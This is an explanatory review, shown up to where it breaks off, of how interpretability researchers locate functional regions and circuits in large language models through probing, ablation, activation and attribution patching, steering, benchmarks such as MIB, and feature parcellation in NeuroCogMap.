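# Functional parcels and capability hierarchies in large language models: how systematic intervention locates them

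## What does it mean to say that a language model has functional regions?

Meta's 2024 language model Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, the units that carry information from one word of a text to another. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), Bair, Xu and colleagues switched off five of these heads. The model's score on a test of school mathematics fell by about 40 points, while its average on four general tests fell by one point.

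Large language models are neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody assigns their internal parts to mathematics or grammar, but some researchers hold that training organizes the parts into functional regions, which are groups that contribute a great deal to one kind of task and little to others, much as areas of the human brain do. They call an ability defined by a set of tasks, such as arithmetic, a capability, and they try to find out which parts each capability depends on. Other researchers have looked for such regions and found none, or found them only under some definitions. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a part and what an experiment must show before a group of parts can be called a region.

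### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer receives its text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of (typically) several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. A layer does not replace a vector. It computes something from it and adds the result, so that each token position carries a running total, the residual stream, from which every layer takes its input and to which it adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this as a sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the residual stream h after layer n is

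h(n) = h(0) + A(1) + F(1) + A(2) + F(2) + … + A(n) + F(n)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector, A is what the attention heads of a layer add, and F is what its feed-forward block adds.

Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For every token, a head computes short vectors called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the results into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the values and adds the result to the residual stream. In a sentence that begins "The keys on the cabinet", a head might carry the fact that "keys" is plural to the last position, where the model has to choose between "is" and "are".

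The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the model's neurons. In the original design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the scaled vector to the stream. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information, while feed-forward blocks transform it and often retrieve facts.

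Because the contributions add up, an experimenter can delete one head's term from the sum and let the rest of the model run, which is called ablation. The deletion removes exactly that head's contribution, but the later layers then compute from a changed total, so the final effect is seldom a simple subtraction.

### Why single neurons make poor regions

Many neurons in a language model are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single neuron that may be active for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names. This makes it hard to define a region as a list of neurons, which would be possible if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing.

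The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates it with colours. Two numbers can encode red as (1,0) and blue as (0,1). Purple can be added as (1,1), but each number then responds to two colours. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to do the same thing when trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Directions that are not at right angles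 interfere, so one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours, but this is rarely a problem for features that seldom occur together. Large networks also have room for far more features than these two-dimensional examples suggest, because the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for full-sized language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own, so finding such neurons does not prove superposition.

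Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the mixing. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first, usually at one layer. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, commonly four to eight times as long in the middle layers, and then rebuilds h from it:

h ≈ Dz, with most entries of z equal to zero

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt vector and the amount of activity in z. Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the model's activations, called an SAE feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They hope that a feature will respond to one thing where a neuron might respond to four, and many features do come closer to this than neurons. But in a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the features are hardly ever active, others duplicate one another, and a specific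 feature can absorb a general one, so that the general feature stays inactive on cases it should cover. Even when an SAE rebuilds h with low error, the model may not use the directions the SAE has found.

A network's functions can be partly separate even when most of its neurons do not specialise in one function. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied small recurrent networks trained on 11 laboratory tasks. They compared two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with one kind of nonlinear function, 74% of the neurons specialised in one of the two tasks. In networks with another kind, only 30% did, and no division of the neurons into two sets let the experimenters cleanly damage one task without the other. Their score for a clean separation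 was 0.00 when they grouped neurons by the tasks they responded to, and 0.08 after a search for a better grouping. It rose to 0.47 when they instead used directions that combine the activity of many neurons. The two tasks therefore had partly separate machinery, which could not be found by examining neurons one at a time. Saha and colleagues also report separate directions for syntax and meaning in language models, but the evidence is weaker because they tested whether sentences with similar grammar or similar meaning lay close together along those directions, not whether they could damage one function and spare the other.

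### What the idea owes to brain science

For a long time, injuries were one of the few ways to infer what a part of the human brain does, as *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* recounts. If a patient with damage to one part can no longer do a task, that part was presumably involved in it. This inference is weak when it rests on a single patient, because the task may simply be harder than those the patient can still do, in which case damage anywhere would have impaired it first.

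Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. Two patients in *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* show this pattern. Patient 1 named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of spoken words, while Patient 5 repeated every word but named only 28% of the pictures. Neither task can simply be the harder one, because each patient did poorly on the task that the other did well on.

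Research on numbers and language shows how much the second half of the pattern adds. Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015) reviewed earlier patient studies in *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*. In tasks such as reading aloud or reciting a sequence, they counted eleven findings of patients who did better with numbers than with letters, and none of the opposite. This could be because numbers are easier. In tasks that depend on meaning, they counted five findings in each direction, which a difference in difficulty alone cannot explain.

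Even a double dissociation does not show where either ability is located. Patients 1 and 5 belonged to a group of 30 with damage to the same bundle of nerve fibres, and across the group the two scores tended to rise and fall together. Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023), in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, stress that breaking one part of a system can stop a function that the whole system performs, and that patients often regain part of what they lost. The same caution applies to language models because, according to *Systemic neuropsychology*, a substantial older literature shows that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks, including artificial ones, that have no separable components in any strong sense.

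The second idea borrowed from neuroscience is the parcellation, a map that divides the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, into areas that differ from their neighbours. The best known recent one, by Glasser and colleagues in 2016, has 180 areas in each hemisphere. They averaged scans of 210 healthy young adults, and *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* notes that 97 of the 180 areas were new. They drew the borders using cortical thickness, the content of myelin (the fatty sheath around nerve fibres), connections to other areas and activity during tasks. According to *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, they computed how steeply each measure changed from point to point and put a border where the steepest changes in several measures coincided. Anatomists then reviewed the borders. A border that appears in several independent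 measurements is less likely to be an accident of any one of them.

Neuroscientists also use localisers, which are contrasts between two conditions that differ in one respect. To find the regions that process language, they scan people reading sentences and lists of non-words, then select the regions that respond more to the sentences. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, summarise the resulting view that the brain has a language network that responds to both grammar and word meaning but not to mathematics, music or computer code. They note that some critics think this view relies too heavily on which regions respond in scans, while others doubt that the form of language can be separated from its use at all.

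### What carries over to a model

The procedures carry over well to language models, and in some ways they work better there. An experimenter can record the activity of every component on every input, and can remove any component and then restore it, so the same model can be tested with many different lesions. Human lesions come from accidents and strokes, so researchers can't choose where they occur.

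When researchers speak of a functional region, or parcel, in a language model, they mean a set of features or components that respond alike, wherever these are in the model. A cortical parcel, by contrast, is a patch of tissue made up of neighbouring cells. A transformer's layers have an order, but the order of neurons within a layer does not matter, because shuffling them along with their connections would not change the text the model produces. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a parcel that they associate with detecting contradictions, whose active features lie in layers 4 to 7, 11, 13 and 15. They borrow the logic of cortical parcellation "without implying biological equivalence". A parcel of this sort also has no border on which independent measurements could agree. It depends on which features the researchers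 started from, how they measured similarity and how many groups they asked for, so it is easier to produce a set of parcels than to show that the model really divides that way.

### Four claims that are easy to run together

"This region handles arithmetic" can mean four different things, and they need different experiments.

It can mean that the components *respond* to arithmetic, that is, they are more active on sums than on other text. A localiser shows this preference, and the degree of preference is called selectivity. Saha and colleagues describe selectivity as a proxy for the causal test that researchers would ideally want. A component that is active on sums may be responding to digits, which also appear in dates and prices, and its output may not affect the answer.

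It can mean that researchers can *read* something about the sum from the components' activity, such as whether it will be larger than 100. To test this, they train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations as its input. A probe can succeed even when no single component shows any preference, because it combines many weak signals. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore class probing as a method that establishes correlation, to be followed up with interventions.

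A stronger claim is that the components are necessary for the task. To test it, the researcher ablates them and measures how much the score drops. The drop means little without comparison tasks, because removing some heads harms performance on almost everything, and those heads are not specific to arithmetic. The method of removal matters too. Hanna and colleagues warn that setting a component to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, which may be enough to lower the score.

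Finally, the components may be *sufficient*, meaning that the model can still do the task when the researcher ablates everything else. A small set of components and connections that passes this test is a circuit. Circuits generally take up no more than 5% of a model, according to Hanna and colleagues, and researchers establish each one for a particular task and set of examples. If a model has two separate ways of adding numbers, either may be sufficient and neither is necessary. The five heads in Llama are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept only the heads specific to a task and switched off most of the others, the model did poorly. Calling the five "the mathematics heads" therefore overstates their role a little, because much of the work happens elsewhere in the model.

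### Built in or grown

Engineers can also divide a model on purpose. Hanna and colleagues call this *architectural* modularity and distinguish it from *emergent* modularity, which arises during training without being designed. Mixture-of-experts models are the common example of the architectural kind. Their feed-forward blocks come in several copies, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers do this mostly to save computation, so having separate experts does not by itself mean that one has learned grammar and another arithmetic.

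In a standard transformer every token passes through every layer, and any specialisation has to emerge during training. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent in a simpler network, an image-recognition model trained on both faces and objects that split into two largely separate parts without instruction. Han and colleagues suggest why training might favour such splits. If the same neurons serve two kinds of computation, the signals can interfere while the model is running, and a training step that improves one skill can harm the other. Separate neurons avoid both problems. The argument is plausible, but there is also an opposing pressure towards superposition, in which a limited number of neurons serve as many features as possible. Only experiments can show which pressure is stronger in a large language model,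 and their results are mixed. Han and colleagues report largely separate neurons for language and for three kinds of reasoning. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits and found little overlap between grammatical tasks and reasoning tasks, but they found hardly more among the grammatical tasks themselves, which should overlap a good deal if they share a single language region.

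## How do researchers find out what a component does?

Most methods start from two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The keys" and "The key". A language model should continue the first with "are" and the second with "is". Because only the noun differs, any difference in the model's activity must come from it. Here, "The keys" is the original input and "The key" is the alternative.

Researchers also need a measure of how well the model does the task. Before it picks the next token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. For this pair, a convenient metric is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose it is 3.0 after "The keys" and −2.0 after "The key" (the numbers in this example are illustrative). The researcher wants to find which components of the model turn a one-letter change in the prompt into a difference of 5.0 in the metric.

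### Recording activity

Of these methods, the activation contrast requires the least computation. A researcher runs several hundred pairs of sentences through the model, each pair consisting of a singular and a plural version. The researcher then averages each component's activity separately over the singular and plural sentences and ranks the components by the difference. A neuron that averages 2.0 on plurals and 0.5 on singulars would rank high, even if it responds only to a final "s" and not to plurality itself.

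Ranking by difference also tends to pick out neurons whose activity is already large, whatever the topic. Hanna and colleagues point out that a few outlier neurons reach values up to 20 times those of others in their layer, and that merely rounding these values can ruin a model's performance. Switching such neurons off damages performance on the chosen task and on everything else, so a researcher who tests only that task could mistake the damage for confirmation. Hanna and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier claim to have found a language network in models.

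The simplest kind of probe is linear. It takes the activation vector h at, say, the last position in layer 10, computes w·h + b, and predicts "plural" if the result is positive. The researcher fits the weights w and constant b on some of the sentences and tests the probe on the rest. If it predicts those accurately, layer 10 contains the noun's number in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

A researcher can check whether the model also uses this information by altering h and seeing whether the model's output changes with the probe's. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ran such checks on the tuned lens, a trained linear map that turns a middle layer's activations into a prediction of the model's final output. If an alteration changes the lens's prediction but not the model's output, the lens may be relying on information that the model does not use. An alternative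 lens, which they built from the model's later layers, followed the model's output more closely at every layer.

### Removing a component

Ablation changes the computation itself by replacing a component's activity, and the result depends heavily on the replacement. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zero, mean ablation with the component's average over many inputs, and resample ablation with its value on another input chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation uses the component's value on a matched alternative input, so that the component acts as it would for "The key" while the rest of the model processes "The keys".

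For many components, zero is an extreme value rather than a neutral one. Imagine a head that always adds between 4 and 6 along some direction of the residual stream, a little more for plurals than for singulars. The later layers have learned to work with totals that include about 5 from this head. Setting the head to zero gives them a total that never occurred in training, which alone may cause errors. The score can then fall a long way even though the head carried very little information. Mean ablation would replace the head's output with 5, which is a milder change, but an average of many activation vectors can also be a combination that no real input produces.

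Li and Janson call the loss of information *deletion* and the harm done by the replacement value *spoofing*. Spoofing happens when the new value makes later layers treat the sentence as a different one, or when it contradicts what they receive from other components. Only deletion shows how important the component was. To keep spoofing low, Li and Janson use optimal ablation, which replaces the component with the constant that does the least harm:

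a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Let M(x) be the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) its output with the component fixed at a, and L a measure of the difference between them. Researchers look for the constant a that does the least damage, meaning the lowest average L across inputs. They usually start from the component's mean and adjust it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. This includes random replacements, because their expected damage is an average over the constants they could take, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

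They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. By their reasoning, almost nine-tenths of the typical damage under zero ablation came from inserting a zero rather than from losing the component's information. The methods also ranked components differently. Counterfactual ablation's ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with optimal ablation's ranking, but only 0.59 with zero ablation's.

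Optimal ablation needs no matched pairs, which is its main practical advantage over counterfactual ablation. But it requires some training for every component or set of components a researcher tests, and even the best constant may slightly distort the later layers' computations.

The choice of replacement may matter less when researchers are testing whether ablation harms one task more than another. Han and colleagues ablated the 0.1% of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that mattered most for one language task, then tested the model on other language tasks. Accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.6 points with counterfactual values, 6.2 with means and 8.5 with zeros. Counterfactual values do the most damage because they push the model towards the wrong answer, while a mean mostly removes information. With all three methods, the drop on tasks outside language stayed below one point.

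### Swapping in activity from the other sentence

Counterfactual ablation is also called activation patching. In the simplest version, the researcher runs the model on "The key" and saves every activation, then runs it on "The keys" and records a metric of 3.0. The researcher then runs "The keys" again, but overwrites one component's activation with the saved one. If the metric falls to 1.8, that component accounts for 1.2 of the 5.0 difference between the two inputs. The saved activation comes from real text, so it lies within the component's normal range. Because the two inputs differ only in number, the patch leaves most of the information in the component's activation unchanged.

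The alternative prompt therefore determines what the experiment tests. If the researcher used "The doors" instead, the right verb would still be "are", and the experiment would barely detect a component that carries grammatical number. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, the paper that introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, that the counterfactual input largely defines the task. Good pairs are also hard to make. Han and colleagues had to discard any pair whose prompts differed in token length, and *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes making pairs as the practical bottleneck that has kept much of this research to a small set of standard tasks. For a broad behaviour such as writing politely, there may be no obvious matching sentence.

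Researchers can also run the swap in reverse, by damaging the input and then restoring one component at a time. To find where a model recalls facts, an earlier study added random noise to the subject of sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and looked for components whose restoration brought back "Paris". Li and Janson repeated the experiment on GPT-2-XL with an optimal constant in place of the noise, and the recovery was concentrated in fewer layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last position recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers there recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The choice of how to damage the input can therefore make a region look more diffuse than it is.

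A patch can also cover just one direction in a component's activity, which tests for a specific intermediate step. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one. If a researcher finds the direction that stores the carry and overwrites it with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of finding such directions. A method that learns the direction from the results of patches did best overall, and SAE features did no better than ordinary neurons. But even with the best method, patching the carry direction in Llama-3.1-8B gave the predicted answer in only 65% of cases at the best layer, compared with 99% for the final answer to easy science questions.

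Errors in activation patching usually come from testing components one at a time. If two attention heads both carry the information that a noun is plural, patching either one may change nothing, because the other still supplies it. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, compare this to a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping only one would not have saved the prisoner, so testing each soldier separately would wrongly suggest that neither caused the death.

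### Estimating every swap at once

Patching is also slow, since each component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to test, one for each neuron at each position, when the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla reads a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation that also produces gradients during training. The score of a neuron is

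(activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient of the task metric

The gradient is the rate at which the metric changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. The neuron with activations of 2.0 on "The keys" and 0.5 on "The key" has a gradient of 0.4, so its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Patching this neuron would therefore lower the metric by an estimated 0.6, from 3.0 to 2.4. A neuron with no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero even if it distinguishes the two nouns. A neuron that strongly influences the verb also scores zero if its activation is the same on both nouns.

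This straight-line estimate assumes that the slope at the original activation holds all the way to the alternative. Kramár and colleagues describe two situations in which it misses important components. In the first, the original activation lies on a flat part of a curve. Suppose a head splits its attention between two words, and a score of 6 gives "keys" 99.8% of the weight. The slope there is only about 0.0025. If the patch lowers the score by 8, the predicted loss is two percentage points, but the weight actually drops to 12%. In the second, a component affects the output through two routes that nearly cancel. If the true effects are 10 and −9, the total is 1, and an error of about a tenth in the second effect can make the estimate zero.

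The estimate can also be too high. Edin and colleagues give an example in which X = 3 feeds two quantities, Q = 4X = 12 and K = 5X = 15, which the model multiplies to get 180. Setting X to zero would lower the product by 180, but the gradient method predicts a drop of 360 because it counts X's contribution once through Q and again through K. They correct this by dividing the gradient by two wherever the model multiplies two such quantities.

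Integrated gradients, a common remedy for the flat-curve problem, averages the slope at several points between the alternative and the original. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead corrects attribution patching by estimating how the slope changes. It reports that the plain method underestimated one attention head's effect by a factor of 4.4. In one test on completing years, the plain method found 70% of the five heads that mattered most under real patching, and the corrected method found 83%. Both found only about half of the top 20 heads, so the lower part of such a ranking deserves little trust. Kramár and colleagues recommend using attribution patching as a filter, checking the highest-scoring components with real patches, and then patching random subsets of the others to estimate how much the filter may have missed.

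### Adding a direction

In steering, the researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and watches what happens to its behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

In the example, v could be the average activation on plural sentences minus the average on singular ones, and α sets the strength. If the model now continues "The key" with "are", the direction v can cause the plural. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered small sets of neurons in a task where the model must go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Changing the neurons that represented the intermediate step changed the answer.

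Steering tests whether researchers can control a behavior, and it is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces that behavior. With a large α, the activations leave their usual range, as they do under zero ablation, and the model may produce plurals through a mechanism it never otherwise uses. Steering is also a poor way to locate a function, because a vector added to the residual stream at layer 10 can affect every later layer, and any of them might produce the change in output. A random vector of the same length is a useful comparison, since a large enough vector in almost any direction will change the model's output somehow.

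### From components to circuits

Scores for single components do not show how the components work together, so researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the feed-forward blocks, the input and the output. Every component adds to the residual stream and later components read from it, so each node has an edge to every later node. One of a node's edges can matter even when most of its others do not. For example, a head might pass the information that "keys" is plural to one late feed-forward block and have no useful effect on the others.

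Edge attribution patching scores each edge by multiplying the change in the sender's output between "The keys" and "The key" by the gradient of the metric at the receiver's input. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores as a candidate circuit, then runs the model on "The keys" while every edge outside the circuit carries the value it had for "The key". Because most edges now carry values from the singular input, the model should answer "is" unless the circuit contains what it needs to produce "are".

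The result of this test is the circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted))

In the example, the full model scores 3.0 and the model with every edge corrupted scores −2.0. If the circuit scores 2.25, its faithfulness is 4.25 / 5 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues use this value as their cut-off and look for the smallest number of top-ranked edges that reaches it. They don't aim higher because gaining the last few percent would add many unimportant edges. Their circuit for subject–verb agreement contained on average 0.71% of a model's edges. A faithfulness above 1 usually means that the circuit has left out edges that work against the right answer.

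A faithful circuit may still leave out a second mechanism that does the same job. To look for one, Arora and colleagues also ablate the circuit and keep everything else. If the circuit is complete, the rest of the model should do no better than a fully ablated one. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons came close to passing both tests on subject-verb agreement, which is surprisingly few given that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In a larger set of 500 neurons for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", those active at the subject and the word after it were mostly in the middle layers and generally encoded whether the subject was plural. Neurons in the last layers, active just before the verb, encoded whether the verb was singular or plural.

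Faithfulness depends on how the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Li and Janson searched GPT-2 small for the best 1,000-edge circuit for the Mary and John task under each type of ablation. With optimal ablation, the circuit's error was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. According to *CircuitKIT*, switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

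### How the methods rank

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark makes them comparable by fixing the tasks, the pairs and the ablation. Its tasks are choosing the right name, simple arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise it in two ways, where k is the share of edges in the circuit:

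CPR = ∫ f(k) dk  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

The first, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well. The second, the circuit–model distance, is zero when the circuit behaves exactly like the model. A faithfulness of 1.5 raises the first score but counts as an error of 0.5 in the second. For mapping a model, the second is usually the better guide, because a map should also include the parts that hold performance back. These are some of the distances that Mueller and colleagues report (lower is better, and a dash means that they did not run the method):

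| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge in turn | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| The same, with averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
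| Learning which edges to keep | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – |

Edge attribution patching with averaged gradients did best on average, narrowly ahead of several other methods. Selecting whole components did badly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges. Oddly, actually patching every edge did worse on Qwen-2.5 than approximating the result. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples when patching every edge because it is slow, but they also point out that the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of changing thousands together.

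Researchers also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so that they could test methods for finding circuits against it. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, which is the chance that it scores an edge inside the true circuit above one outside it. This is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the method still gets many edges wrong, and a faithful circuit found in an ordinary model may contain similar errors.

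Later work has mostly refined these methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. One team averaged the scores of four existing methods and raised the performance ratio on the GPT-2 names task from 1.85 to 2.43, but the distance stayed at 0.03. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that some edges seemed to help on one sample of a task's examples and hurt on another. They removed these unstable edges and matched or slightly improved the best distances on several tasks. On colour questions in Llama-3.1, however, their distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for averaged gradients. Edin and colleagues reached the top of the benchmark with gradients that account for interactions between components. The second-order method in *When Attribution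 Patching Lies* beat both standard versions of edge attribution patching in five of six settings.

A method can outscore its rivals without giving a better map of the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) introduced a method that learns importance scores through training and reached very high performance ratios. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found that most of this lead came from circuits with a faithfulness above 1, meaning that they favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. On its own tasks, it found that the Matryoshka method had the highest performance ratio for faithfulness but the worst distance. The best methods are now so close on simple tasks that the choice of metric can decide which one ranks first, while on harder tasks there is still a clear gap between circuit and model.

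### Controls

If removing 200 chosen neurons lowers a model's score by 20 points, the researcher should also remove 200 random neurons from the same layers, several times, and measure the drop each time. Because of the outliers, the random neurons should also have activations of similar size. Bair and colleagues go further and search by ablating random groups. Random controls can also be too easy to beat. When Hanna and colleagues compared their circuits with random sets of edges, nearly every pair of circuits overlapped more than chance would produce, although the median overlap was only 0.11. Much of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks that every circuit included, whatever the task.

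Testing on unrelated tasks is a stricter control. Han and colleagues compare neurons that are important for one kind of task with equally many that are important for another, so both sets contain influential neurons. Selectivity depends on how many neurons are ablated. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.05% for a task lowered scores by 15.0 points on related tasks and 1.2 on unrelated ones. With the top 5%, the losses were 43.0 and 16.6 points, and the set no longer looked very selective. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do their reasoning tasks. There, language separated from the other tasks, but the kinds of reasoning did not separate from one another. This suggests that the finer divisions in the larger models do not simply reflect the vocabulary of the test questions.

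Finally, researchers need several datasets to test for one ability. A component that passes on the number of the most recent noun would look like an agreement component on "The keys", but it would favour the wrong verb after "The athlete that the managers like", where the subject is singular and the nearest noun is plural. Arora and colleagues include sentences of this type, but they searched for a separate circuit for each type, so their scores do not show whether the same neurons handle all of them. Han and colleagues tested whether sets of neurons transfer between tasks by scoring each set only on tasks they had not used to choose it.

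## How can a model's internal features be grouped into parcels?

To make a parcellation, researchers record how thousands of a model's components respond to a wide range of texts, group the ones that respond alike, and then ask what each group does. An ablation or patching experiment usually starts instead from a known task, such as subject–verb agreement, and looks for the components behind it. The main example of a parcellation is NeuroCogMap, which Sun and colleagues published in July 2026. It covers three models, and its principal atlas sorts 25,968 SAE features of Gemma2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, into 270 parcels.

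### From answers to response profiles

Sun and colleagues drew their texts from about 50 public datasets, including school mathematics, logic problems, computer code, news articles and short stories for children. Each example pairs a question with its target answer. The model reads both together, so it does not have to solve anything, and the researchers record the activity of its SAE features. They use only the activity on the answer, split the answer into sentences, and average each feature's activity over the tokens in each sentence.

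The result is a large table with a row for every sentence and a column for every feature. Each column is that feature's response profile. A feature that responds to sums would have high values in the rows for arithmetic answers and zeros almost everywhere else.

Averaging a feature's activity over a sentence hides how that activity is spread across tokens. In a ten-token sentence, a feature with an activity of 10 on one token and zero on the rest gets the same value, 1, as a feature with an activity of 1 on every token. The datasets also supply the answers, so a parcel for algebra shows that some features respond to algebraic text but does not show that the model could have produced the solution itself.

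### Which features enter the map

Gemma2-2B has 26 layers, and the SAE for each layer has 16,384 features, so the full table would have 425,984 columns. Sun and colleagues keep only features that are active on more than 3% of the sentences and whose activity varies at least slightly. They also drop the tenth of the sentences with the least total activity. For each remaining feature they compute a selectivity index,

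G = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²)

where x is the feature's response profile. Take two features and four sentences. The profile (1, 1, 1, 1) has a mean of 1 and a mean square of 1, so G = 1 − 1/1 = 0. The profile (0, 0, 0, 4) also has a mean of 1, but its mean square is 16/4 = 4, so G = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. More generally, a feature that is equally active on a fraction p of the sentences and silent on the rest has G = 1 − p. For Gemma2-2B, the researchers kept the half of the features with the higher values.

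G measures only how concentrated a feature's activity is. A feature active on a random tenth of the sentences scores 0.9, the same as one active on the tenth that deal with arithmetic. So the index removes features that respond to nearly everything, and the clustering step has to group the rest by what they have in common.

The 25,968 features that remain after filtering are about 6% of those available. If the last step removed half of what was left, the earlier filters must have removed about 88% of all features, presumably because most of those features were inactive on at least 97% of the sentences. SAEs are meant to produce features that are rarely active, so a feature for one chemical element or one programming command could easily fall below the 3% threshold. The atlas therefore covers fairly common features and may miss functions that depend on rare ones.

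### Clustering the profiles

Before comparing profiles, Sun and colleagues scale them all to the same overall strength, so that only differences in pattern count. They then use singular value decomposition to compress each profile from a very long list of numbers to the fewest that preserve 80% of the variation.

The clustering resembles k-means, a standard method. It starts with k groups, puts each feature in the group it fits best, recomputes the average profile of each group, and repeats. The cost of putting feature j in parcel p is

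J(j, p) = 1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01 × d

where z is the feature's compressed profile, μ is the parcel's average profile, and d is the average distance, in layers, between the feature and the parcel's current members. The cosine is 1 when two profiles have the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.

The distance penalty is small, but it can decide close cases. Suppose a feature in layer 10 has a cosine of 0.60 with a parcel whose members are all in layer 10, and a cosine of 0.65 with a parcel whose members are all in layer 20. Subtracting each cosine from 1 and adding the penalty gives 0.40 for the nearby parcel and 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45 for the distant one. The feature joins the nearby parcel because its total is lower, even though the feature's responses fit the distant parcel better. Sun and colleagues want parcels that are coherent across layers without being confined to one. When a parcel's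 features lie in neighbouring layers, some of that closeness comes from the method, so it is weak evidence that the function sits at a certain depth.

The finished parcels contain between 19 and 577 features, with a median of 82. Other clustering settings gave largely similar groups.

### How many parcels?

A clustering method of this kind returns as many groups as the researcher asks for. Sun and colleagues tried 30 values of k, from 10 to 300 in steps of 10, and scored each one:

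C(k) = 0.4 × Gap(k) + 0.3 × Q(k) + 0.3 × (1 − R(k))

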